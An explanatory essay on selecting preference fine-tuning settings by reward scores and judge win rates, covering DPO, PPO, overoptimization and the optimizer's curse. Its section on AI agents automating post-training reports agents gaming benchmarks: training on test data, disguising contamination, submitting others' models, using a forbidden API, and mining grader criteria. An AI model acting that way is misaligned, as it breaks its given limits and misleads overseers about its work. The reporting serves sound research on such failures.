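# Choosing the settings of preference fine-tuning by reward scores and judge win rates

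## How preference fine-tuning works and which settings must be chosen

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training, in which developers train the model to give the kinds of answers that people choose when they compare two side by side. It follows supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers and so learns to reply to a question instead of just continuing the text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists one further stage, reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning deals mostly with style and with qualities that nobody can write down as a rule.

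Because no program can check that sort of quality, developers use a *proxy*, an automated score in place of human judgement. They use it to guide the training and usually also to choose the settings that every method requires them to fix beforehand: how strongly to keep the model near its starting point, how large to make each update, and how long to train. Settings chosen this way may favour answers that score well, for example because they are long or flattering, but that people would reject.

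### Preference pairs and the reward model

Preference fine-tuning uses a set of preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, with the better one marked. A person may choose the better answer, though a strong language model now often does. Some developers skip the comparison. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same book, describes how the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their "chosen" answers from a large model and their "rejected" ones from a very small model of the same family.

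A *reward model* generalizes from these pairs to any answer. It is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical account of paired contests in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two scores. Write y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one:

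P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of zero gives a 50% chance, a gap of one gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

reward model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over the pairs. Only differences matter here. Adding ten to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 4 means nothing until one knows what else scores 4. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt an early OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts and shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero. Their results also show how rough a proxy can be. On held-out comparisons, many between summaries from systems absent from the training pairs, their 1-billion-parameter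 reward model picked the human favourite 63% of the time and their 6.9-billion-parameter one 69%.

### Reward minus a charge for drift

A model that maximized the reward alone could wander into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for drift:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. The *KL divergence* measures how far π's answer probabilities have moved from π₀'s. In *Regularization*, Lambert estimates it in practice by drawing many answers from π, computing the log-probability of each answer y to its prompt x under both models, and averaging the difference log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x). The KL penalty is zero when the models are identical and large when π often produces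 answers that π₀ would almost never give.

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of drift. Huang and colleagues set it at 0.05, so a drift of 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) lowers the reward by one point. At β = 0.2, the same drift would lower it by four points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say this penalty keeps the model in the range where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

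### Policy gradients, best-of-n and DPO

The older way to optimize this objective is policy-gradient reinforcement learning. In each round, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimizer then changes the weights to make answers that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an extra network to predict it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean, as (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

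PPO and GRPO both usually include a clipping rule: once the probability of a sampled piece of text has moved by more than a set proportion in the favoured direction, commonly 20%, that batch pushes it no further. The rule limits how fast the model changes from one round to the next, but the model can still drift far from the reference model over hundreds of rounds. A KL penalty limits that drift, which PPO code normally subtracts from the reward and GRPO adds as a separate term in the loss. The penalty is optional, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that developers who train models on checkable reasoning problems often switch it off.

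Best-of-n sampling optimizes against the same reward model and changes no weights. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use an exact formula for how far this moves the distribution of answers from the original model's:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The distance is about 1.8 nats for n = 16, about 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest number tried. It grows slowly, while the compute required grows in proportion to n, so the method is better suited to research than to use in a product.

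Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the objective above, which pairs every reward function with one optimal model. Read backwards, that solution makes any model π the optimal one for the reward

β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + (a term that depends only on the prompt)

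Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

This expression uses only the language model, its frozen copy and the stored pairs. Minimizing it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

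β survives the algebra because it was in the objective from the start, and a little arithmetic shows that it still does the same work. Suppose the model is to express 73% confidence in a chosen answer. The quantity inside σ must then equal one, so the two log-ratios must differ by 1/β. At β = 0.1 that is a shift of 10 nats. At β = 0.01 it is 100. A small β thus demands a large change in probabilities to express a given preference, just as a small β in the original objective makes drift cheap. DPO and its relatives, such as SimPO, go by the name of direct preference methods.

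### What each setting does

The learning rate and β strongly affect the results of DPO. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with many combinations of the two and rated the results by Elo, a score calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The best and worst combinations differed by about 295 points, which implies that the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. By comparison, DPO's whole gain over the starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model worse than it started.

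Huang and colleagues published the settings for both of their methods, which gives an idea of the magnitudes:

| Setting | PPO | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Length of training | 1,000,000 sampled answers, about 8.6 passes over the prompts | 92,858 pairs, one pass |
| Batch size | 512 | 64 |
| Sampling temperature in training | 0.7 | none, since the answers already exist |

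The *learning rate* multiplies every update to the weights. If it is too low, the model has hardly changed by the end of training, and if it is too high, the updates overshoot good solutions. Lambert recalls that DPO became popular only after people found out how low its learning rate had to be.

The number of *steps* is the number of updates. In DPO, the batch size and the number of *epochs*, or passes through the data, determine the number of steps. One pass over Huang and colleagues' pairs takes about 1,450 steps. Developers commonly save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, any of which could become the final model.

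*Sampling temperature* controls how random the model's output is. The program divides the model's raw scores for the possible next tokens by the temperature before sampling each token. At 1 the model follows its own probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. In PPO and GRPO, the training temperature affects which answers the reward model scores. If it is very low, the answers are nearly identical and the model learns little from them. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from the scores of a group of identical answers, because each score equals the group mean.

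Evaluation temperature is a separate choice, made after training. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change whether the tuning appears to have worked. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues tested their summarizers at temperatures from 0 to 1, using GPT-4 to compare each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of the time at temperature 0, and PPO won 57% at its best temperature, also 0. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned base model, while DPO's fell much less.

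### Different settings, one distance

β, the learning rate and the number of steps look like separate controls. To a large extent they all change how far the model ends up from the reference model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat that distance as the measure of optimization effort itself and speak of a KL "budget".

Direct evidence shows that the number of steps and β affect how far a model moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that in PPO with no KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Adding the penalty had an effect on answer quality, as measured by a larger reward model, similar to that of stopping the run earlier. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their other settings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment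 Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used direct preference methods to train models of three sizes with seven values of β, and saved four intermediate checkpoints per run. The final divergence clearly depended on β, and divergence kept rising within a single pass through the data. If a model has moved too far, a developer can bring it closer to the start by raising β or taking an earlier checkpoint.

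Lambert instead writes that DPO steps exactly to the solution that β fixes. That is true of the mathematical optimum, but an actual run takes a limited number of small steps and may stop before reaching it. It therefore seems more accurate to say that β sets the solution the run moves toward, while the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it gets. A larger learning rate moves the model further per step. The three settings are not fully interchangeable (a high learning rate can wreck a model in ways that a low β does not), but a change in one can offset a change in another, so tuning them one at a time is risky.

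Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because PPO diverges far more than best-of-n for the same gain in reward. A model can also diverge in ways that don't affect quality, or change its behaviour a great deal while diverging little. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL coefficient to produce runs with different amounts of divergence, but reward did not rise smoothly with divergence, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

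### How a judge's win rate is computed

One common proxy for scoring a finished model is its average reward. The other is its *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a *judge* prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. The judge is a general language model instructed to compare answers.

The evaluator starts with prompts not used in training and a fixed baseline answer for each. In Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues' experiments, the baseline was a human-written summary or, for dialogue, the answer the annotator preferred. Other evaluators use answers from the reference model or a well-known competing model. The tuned model then answers every prompt, and the judge reads each prompt with both answers and picks the better one.

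Judges have habits that distort this. Mahadik and colleagues list a bias towards answers in a certain position, a bias towards length, and a preference for the judge's own output. The usual remedy for position is to ask twice with the order reversed. If both verdicts favour the same answer, it wins. If they conflict, the evaluator records a tie, which normally counts as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of prompts

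If a model wins on 110 of 200 prompts, loses on 60 and ties on 30, its win rate is 62.5% when each tie counts as half a win. The standard error from the choice of prompts alone is about three percentage points. An evaluator who discards ties would report 110 out of 170, or 64.7%. Some benchmarks also publish a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

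The wording of the judge's instructions can also change which method wins. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries using two GPT-4 prompts. DPO won 47% of comparisons when the only criterion was how well a summary covered the important points, and 54% when the prompt added conciseness. Human raters chose the DPO summary 58% of the time.

### Training on a proxy and selecting on one

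A *configuration* is one complete choice of settings, and a *sweep* is training a model with each of several configurations to compare their scores. For every model in their study, Mahadik and colleagues tried learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 millionths, each with β at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, which makes nine runs per model. Adding a third setting, such as one, two or three passes through the data, would raise that to 27.

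Optimization happens at two levels. Within each run, an optimizer takes thousands of small steps, each adjusting the weights to improve the training objective. The developer then computes a win rate for each of the 27 finished models and keeps the model with the highest. This second level is best-of-n again, applied to whole models instead of answers, with n = 27, and it changes no weights. Comparing five checkpoints per run would increase the pool to 135 candidates without further training.

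The training loss is hard to use for choosing settings, so an outside score is needed. In DPO the loss contains β, so its values under different βs are not directly comparable. Mahadik and colleagues also found it a poor guide. They scored each choice from 0 for the best configuration available to 1 for the worst, and picking the lowest loss on held-out pairs averaged 0.62 on judge-scored chat benchmarks.

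That outside score may or may not be the one used in training. In a DPO sweep, the developer can use a judge for the first time at selection. In a PPO sweep, the developer may rank the runs by the same reward model that trained them, and then any error in that model affects both training and selection. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached unusually high KL divergences, around 50 and 85 nats, and earned a higher total reward than the other runs even after the KL penalty. A developer who selected on that reward would have kept them. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the text was words strung together without spaces. This is *overoptimization*, in which the proxy keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

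A judge caught the failure because its weaknesses differed from the reward model's. A sweep with only one score lacks this check. All three settings in the 27-run grid affect how far the model moves from the reference model, ranging from a cautious combination (low learning rate, high β, one pass) to an aggressive one (high learning rate, low β, three passes). Choosing the run with the highest score therefore largely means using that score to choose how far the model should move.

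## How laboratories, researchers and AI agents choose the settings

In published accounts, developers usually pick a model after a sweep by some mixture of a reward model's score, a judge's win rate, benchmarks with checkable answers and human ratings. Most often they choose the settings by the automated scores, and people evaluate only the few models that remain.

In slides for a course on the textbook, Lambert tells students that developers use benchmark numbers to make every training choice, including the settings and which checkpoint to release. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes current practice as a series of rounds in which the model writes new answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and the developer trains on the result. Developers can choose the settings again in every round, so an error in the score can do harm several times.

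### Reward scores first, human raters later

In 2022 the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used its reward model to choose among versions of the supervised fine-tuned model. The loss on held-out example answers began to rise after one epoch, which would normally be a reason to stop. The team trained for 16 epochs anyway, because both the reward model's scores and human ratings kept improving with longer training.

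Meta relied on reward scores more heavily for Llama 2 in 2023. It produced five successive versions of the model by preference fine-tuning, with several candidates for each. To save money and time, Meta's researchers compared the candidates by their scores from the latest reward models and sent only the major versions to human raters. Knowing that the scores could be wrong, they checked them in two ways. Three annotators graded a test set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with the grades. The researchers also scored the tuned models with a more general reward model trained on public data, to see whether they scored well only on Meta's own reward models, and found no divergence. Even so, a candidate that people would have preferred could have been eliminated for its reward score before anyone read its answers.

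Later that year Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tuned its chat model Zephyr with DPO and used a judge's scores to choose the number of epochs. After one epoch the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, a sign that it had begun to memorize them. But its scores kept rising on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades, and Hugging Face released a version trained for three epochs. GPT-4's ratings had also determined the preferred answers in the training data, so the MT-Bench scores cannot show whether the answers were getting better or coming closer to what GPT-4 rates highly.

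### Google's comparison of seventeen methods

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is one of the fullest public records of a preference-tuning sweep. It compared seventeen methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO, using more than 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on Google's own chips. Every run started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained on its task, which was either summarizing Reddit posts or giving helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. For summaries, the researchers trained separately against a 2-billion-parameter reward model and a simple rule that combined word overlap with a length penalty. For dialogue, they used only a reward model.

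The researchers tested 27 combinations of settings for each method, varying three settings over three values each. For every method, they varied the learning rate (0.0000001, 0.000001 or 0.00001) and β (0.05, 0.1 or 0.3). The third setting depended on the method. For PPO it was the sampling temperature (1, 1.5 or 2), and for GRPO it was the number of answers in a group (10, 20 or 50). The researchers consulted the methods' inventors before choosing these values.

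To pick the best runs, the researchers combined the reward with ROUGE-LSum, a measure of how much of a human-written reference reappears, in the same order, in the model's text. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then judged each method's answers against the starting model's on 200 prompts. By the researchers' estimate, it was right about 70% of the time. The judge seems to have seen only the runs already picked, so it ranked the methods but had little influence on their settings. On summaries, GRPO had the highest win rate at 75%, while DPO, IPO and a simpler policy-gradient method tied at 69%. With 200 prompts, a gap of six points could easily be due to chance.

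Low learning rates usually did best. The published list of best settings has 48 entries, one for each of sixteen methods on each of three combinations of task and reward. The lowest learning rate in the grid appears in 33 entries and the highest in none, so the best value may be lower than any tested. Spangher and colleagues also conclude that the best runs tended to have a weak KL penalty, but the list only weakly supports this, since β is 0.05 in 17 entries, 0.1 in 16 and 0.3 in 15.

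Their explanation is that a developer can restrain the model either through small updates or through a strong tie to the reference model, and that doing both restrains it too much. This fits the view that the settings all control how far the model moves from the reference model. However, the ROUGE half of the filter may have favored the cautious settings, because a model that has drifted into odd but high-scoring text shares few phrases with a human-written reference. The result therefore does not show that a reward score alone would pick cautious settings.

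Some runs received high rewards even though the models had collapsed into repeating the same output. The researchers noticed this by comparing reward curves with win rates. One of the failures they print is a summary that only repeats the fragment "increa". They list artificially high rewards among the study's limitations and advise readers to look at both measures.

Many researchers plot reward against KL divergence for a series of checkpoints instead of naming a single best configuration. According to Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, the usual sign of progress is a higher average reward at the same KL budget. They prefer average reward to a win rate because a win rate records only which answer won, even when both are unacceptable. For example, an answer that opens with "I cannot help with that" and then gives dangerous instructions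 anyway might beat one that gives them outright. A reward score could reflect how bad both answers are, provided that the reward model recognizes the trick. The curve also shows how much the model drifted for each gain in reward, which a table of winners doesn't show, although the reward is still a proxy.

### Many benchmarks at once

A general-purpose model has to serve more than one kind of user. For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, the Allen Institute for AI tried a range of learning rates and preference dataset sizes, because preference tuning improved performance only up to a point, then reduced it, and that point varied by task. With a single pass through the data, a smaller dataset means fewer training steps, so both settings control how far the model moves from its starting point.

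The institute's tests cover mathematics, reasoning, code, instruction following, knowledge, safety and chat. The chat test, AlpacaEval, is scored by a judge's length-controlled win rate. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model show that results can improve on one test while getting worse on another. IFEval, in the table below, checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit.

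| Stage of the 32-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval win rate | IFEval score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 83.9 |
| After DPO | 78.6 | 80.6 |
| After reinforcement learning (Olmo 3) | 74.2 | 89.0 |
| After longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) | 69.1 | 93.8 |

DPO raised the judge's win rate by more than nine points but made the model slightly worse at following explicit instructions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then lowered the win rate to its level before DPO and made the model better at competition mathematics, logic puzzles and following instructions. A team that selected on AlpacaEval alone would have stopped at the DPO model. The institute released the later models, so it evidently gave other abilities more weight.

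Noise makes it hard to choose between similar settings by the judge's score. The institute ran its tests three times on each of 14 models and found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.22 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Two configurations that differ by a point on AlpacaEval may therefore be equally good. Repeating the tests helps but takes more computing, and evaluation already took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while the institute developed its recipe on a smaller model.

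### AI agents that do the tuning

Developers increasingly let AI agents run training experiments and choose the settings. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *PostTrainBench*, gave agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI an untuned base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. Each agent had to build its own training pipeline and submit the best-scoring model it could make.

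The 28 tasks pair each of four small base models with each of seven targets. Five targets have checkable answers in mathematics, science, programming and the use of software functions. GPT-5-mini judges the other two. For creative writing, it compares the model's answers with those of a 1.7-billion-parameter baseline, and for health advice, it grades replies to 245 conversations.

This benchmark provides limited evidence about preference fine-tuning because every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning. Rank and colleagues found no use of PPO and only one attempt at DPO, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the writing target. Claude agents sometimes added GRPO, with an answer-checking program instead of a reward model. The logs do show how agents choose settings common to all these methods, such as the number of examples and epochs.

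Rank and colleagues outline one log of Claude Opus 4.5 training a model for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The agent's first attempt, two epochs on about 203,000 examples, hit a time limit 38% of the way through. With less than four hours left, the agent cut this to one epoch on 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of 150 HumanEval problems. With 48 minutes left, it tried two epochs on up to 30,000 examples, reached 37.3% and submitted that model. The time limit restricted which settings the agent could use, and the agent chose among those it tried by their scores on the target benchmark itself.

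Most of the agents' folders contain several numbered versions of the training script, some as many as ten. Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions per task, sometimes more, and GPT-5.3 Codex typically wrote one or two. Rank and colleagues infer that the agents treat the training method as settled and focus on data and settings.

In the March 2026 results, the best agent, Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions. Agents did especially badly on the writing target, where none averaged a win rate above 10.2%, while the official models reached 70.2%.

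Some agents raised the score by breaking the rules. They trained on test questions or disguised them as synthetic data, and one submitted a ready-made model as its own work. A language model that audited a later group of runs flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data, 12 of them from Opus 4.6, the top scorer.

Two incidents involved the targets that GPT-5-mini judges. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in a run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to make training data, but it did so after hours of garbled results on creative writing. Kimi K2.5 read the evaluation files of the health benchmark, extracted the themes and grading criteria, and wrote training data to match. Training on this data could raise the model's score from the judge even if its advice did not improve.

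### How agents search

The best score has risen since March. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* gives 27.9%. The benchmark's team has since released version 1.1, which it hardened against cheating, and version 1.2. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists an official score of 33.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on version 1.1. In the paper's own runs, which used a weaker processor but had many useful datasets already downloaded, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4%.

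RSI-Dojo itself is a collection of 281 practice tasks in which an agent must train a model. The researchers recorded strong agents at work on them and fine-tuned smaller models on the better recordings. A 35-billion-parameter model improved from 13.1% to 30.0% on PostTrainBench as a result. More useful here are their counts of how often a further round of training produced an improvement:

| Agent | Training rounds over 28 tasks | Rounds that brought an improvement | PostTrainBench score |
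| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 586 | 112 (19%) | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 522 | 108 (21%) | 27.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 140 | 57 (41%) | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 202 | 98 (49%) | 36.4% |

GPT-5.4 averaged about 21 rounds per task and GLM-5.2 only five, yet GLM-5.2 finished with the higher score. This doesn't prove that a longer search is useless, because the comparison covers only four agents, which differ in many other ways. Judging by the logs, one reason GPT-5.4 gained so little from its many rounds may be that it favoured tiny experiments, some on a few hundred examples. It also often left the setting that controls where a model ends its answer unchanged, so its models' answers ran too long. Other recorded agents tried one recipe after another without looking at the answers their model was getting wrong.

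The agents often scored early attempts on a small part of the target benchmark to save time. Gao, Yu and colleagues warn that once a model does well on that part, further tuning may improve it only on that part. In the more successful runs, the agents went back to the full benchmark in later rounds.

The researchers also found that a higher final score was a poor guide to which recordings were worth imitating. A model trained on every recording that ended in an improvement scored 26.1% on a shorter version of PostTrainBench. When they also removed recordings with bad working habits, the score was 53.3%. Removing those recordings without checking for an improvement gave 30.7%. The exact figures should be read with caution because the test had only 12 tasks and much of the difference came from one target, function calling, but this is a rare test of selecting recordings by outcome alone.

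There is little evidence on agents that tune against a judge. The shorter PostTrainBench, which follows a setup in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, omits both judged targets, writing and health advice. RSI-Dojo excludes judged tasks on which repeated verdicts varied too much. Agents that made large gains on writing and health advice often used distillation, in which the small model learns from a larger model's answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a larger teacher in ten runs, six of them on those two targets. The gains on those targets may come more from the teacher than from any choice of settings.

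### Optional shortcuts

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether agents will take a gain they have reason to think is false. The agents had to predict numbers or labels from tables of data rather than tune a language model, but they followed the same loop of changing something, checking the score and keeping what helped. The researchers planted a shortcut in each task that would raise the score on a public test but fail on a hidden one. In one task, the same individuals appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up part of the answer for each individual instead of predicting it.

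Across seven agents, the judging models classed 57.1% of final solutions as exploiting the shortcut. An explicit warning in the prompt against such shortcuts made little difference (60.2% without it, 54.0% with it). Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help either. Most agents showed in their logs that they had recognized the problem.

The task closest to choosing settings had labels assigned by coin flip, so no honest method could beat 50%. The smallest version had 20 public test cases. An agent that tried 27 useless predictors there, each guessing independently, would have about an 80% chance of finding one that scored 70% or more. The judging models counted only 16.3% of solutions to this task as cheating. However, agents frequently read the test labels and used them to compare candidate models, and Prasad and colleagues had told the judging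 models not to count this alone as cheating if the final solution scored near 50% on the hidden test. The 16.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often agents used the test labels to choose a model.

### Runs and checks that go unreported

Even a detailed paper can leave out much of the search for settings. Spangher and colleagues describe a grid of 27 combinations for each method, or 1,377 runs across seventeen methods and three task-and-reward pairs, but they report more than 3,500 runs. Repeated runs may explain part of the difference, but nine of the 48 winning entries have a learning rate of 0.0000005, which is not in the described grid, so at least some of the tuning happened outside it. Gao, Yu and colleagues give the learning rate and number of epochs for their fine-tuning but don't explain how they chose them.

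Informal checks by people are even harder to trace. OpenAI has said that its experts spend time talking to each new model before launch, in sessions it calls "vibe checks", but readers cannot tell from this how many candidates the experts tried or how often they overruled a score. If the experts regularly rejected the top-scoring model, human judgement influenced the published settings more than the papers suggest. They had no chance to prefer another model if they only ever saw the top scorer.

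The public record also leans towards small models and open projects. In the November talk, Lambert says that complete post-training at the frontier is fast becoming too expensive for outsiders to study, and that the open literature has large gaps. Agents' logs are in one respect a better record than most papers, because they include the failed attempts as well as the best one. If a paper reports only the best score and not how many configurations were tried, readers cannot estimate how much of the score was luck.

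## Why the best-scoring configuration need not be the best one

A sweep can pick the wrong configuration even when chance plays no part. If a developer ranks runs by the same reward that trained them, the run with the weakest KL penalty tends to score highest, even if its answers are worse. Testing on more prompts reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a score that consistently errs in the same direction, for instance by overrating flattery.

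### A weaker penalty earns more reward

The standard objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence, has an exact solution. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write the ideal tuned model as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer starts from its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its reward. At β = 1, an extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as probable relative to the others. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

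To see what happens as β shrinks, write t for 1/β and differentiate the logarithm of the formula:

d log π(y|x) / dt = r(x, y) − (average reward under π)

Lowering β thus makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the model's current average, and less probable if it is below. Multiplying both sides by π(y|x) × r(x, y) and adding up over all answers gives

d(average reward) / dt = variance of the reward under π

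A variance is never negative, so the average reward never falls as β shrinks, and it rises unless every possible answer to the prompt has the same reward. Since this holds for each prompt, it also holds for the average over prompts. A developer who could train every run to its exact optimum and ranked the runs by average reward would therefore always pick the smallest β in the grid.

Neither subtracting each run's KL penalty from its score nor counting wins instead of averaging rewards solves this problem. Lowering β reduces the penalty for the same drift, so it also raises the best attainable total. And if the reward model decides the winner, lowering β can't reduce the chance of outscoring a fixed baseline answer.

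The quality that people care about need not follow. Write v(x, y) for the true value of an answer. The same calculation gives

d(average true value) / dt = covariance of v and r under π

so quality improves only while the better answers among those the current model gives tend to have the higher rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a related identity, which expresses the whole change from the reference model to the tuned one as a covariance over the reference model's answers.

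Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. A plain one has reference probability 0.60, proxy reward 0 and true value 0. A detailed one has probability 0.39, and both its reward and its true value are 1. A flattering one has probability 0.01 and a reward of 2, but its true value is −2. The formula then gives these results:

| 1/β | Chance of the flattering answer | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL divergence (nats) |
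| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (reference model) | 1% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 4% | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 32% | 1.28 | −0.02 | 1.30 |

As the penalty loosens, the model first comes to favour the detailed answer over the plain one, and the average reward and the average true value both rise. The average true value peaks at about 0.54, near β = 0.8, and then falls as the model flatters more often. With no penalty, the model would always flatter, giving a reward of 2 and a true value of −2.

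Checking the reward model before training would probably not have revealed the problem. On the reference model's answers, proxy reward and true value correlate at 0.72, because only one answer in a hundred is flattering. On the answers of the model tuned at 1/β = 3, the correlation is −0.85 with the same reward model, because the mix of answers has changed.

Real training doesn't reach the exact solution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering harmful requests safely. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 10,000, came close to this limit. PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even though they ran an extensive sweep for each method and reported the best run.

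With an imperfect optimizer, a larger β can score higher than a very small one, because the run with the very small β may become unstable and lose reward, or stop before it has moved far. In Google's sweep, where the researchers picked winners partly on word overlap, the smallest β won hardly more often than the other two. In practice, then, a smaller β only tends to give a higher training reward. This tendency should get stronger as optimizers improve, which would make the training reward a worse guide to choosing β.

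The argument also doesn't show that the smallest β tested is a bad choice. In the example, a developer who tried only values of 1 and above would have ended up with the best row of the table. Whoever sets the lower end of the grid therefore in effect chooses β, and the reward doesn't help with that choice. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may barely change if β is too large, and may lose coherence or stray from the topic if β is too small.

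A sweep scored by a proxy other than the training reward, such as a judge, can peak inside the grid. This is because the slope of the judge's average score is the covariance between that score and the training reward, and this covariance can turn negative. In DPO, the reward implied by the preference pairs replaces the training reward.

### Chance inflates the winner's score

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on their article, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its true value minus its estimate is therefore no greater than the same difference for the truly best option,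 which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. So the chosen option's true value is below its estimate on average, unless the truly best option is certain to be chosen.

Suppose a developer sweeps 27 configurations, all of which would win exactly 50% of comparisons in the long run, and tests each on 200 prompts with no ties. Each measured win rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 27 win rates will be about 57% on average, or about two standard errors above the true rate. If the developer had tested only that configuration, 57% would roughly pass the usual test of statistical significance.

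The choice does no harm here, because the configurations are equally good. When they differ, noise can also make a worse one score highest. Smith and Winkler calculated how often this happens with three options. Their original article understated how much the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, and they published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). If the true values are one standard error apart, the best option scores highest 73% of the time, and the winner's estimate is too high by 0.54 standard errors on average. With 200 prompts, one standard error is 3.5 points, so the average overstatement is about 1.9 points. If the gaps are twice as wide, the best option scores highest 92% of the time.

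The errors in a sweep are usually not independent, because the developer normally tests every configuration on the same prompts against the same baseline answers. If the sample happens to include many prompts with weak baseline answers, all 27 win rates go up together. This shared error doesn't change the ranking, so only the error specific to each configuration can favour the winner.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, e the standard deviation of their individual errors, and κ the average of the highest of K standard normal draws (1.03 for K = 4, about 2.0 for K = 27). If everything is normally distributed and the test items are fresh, their result simplifies to

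winner's average overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

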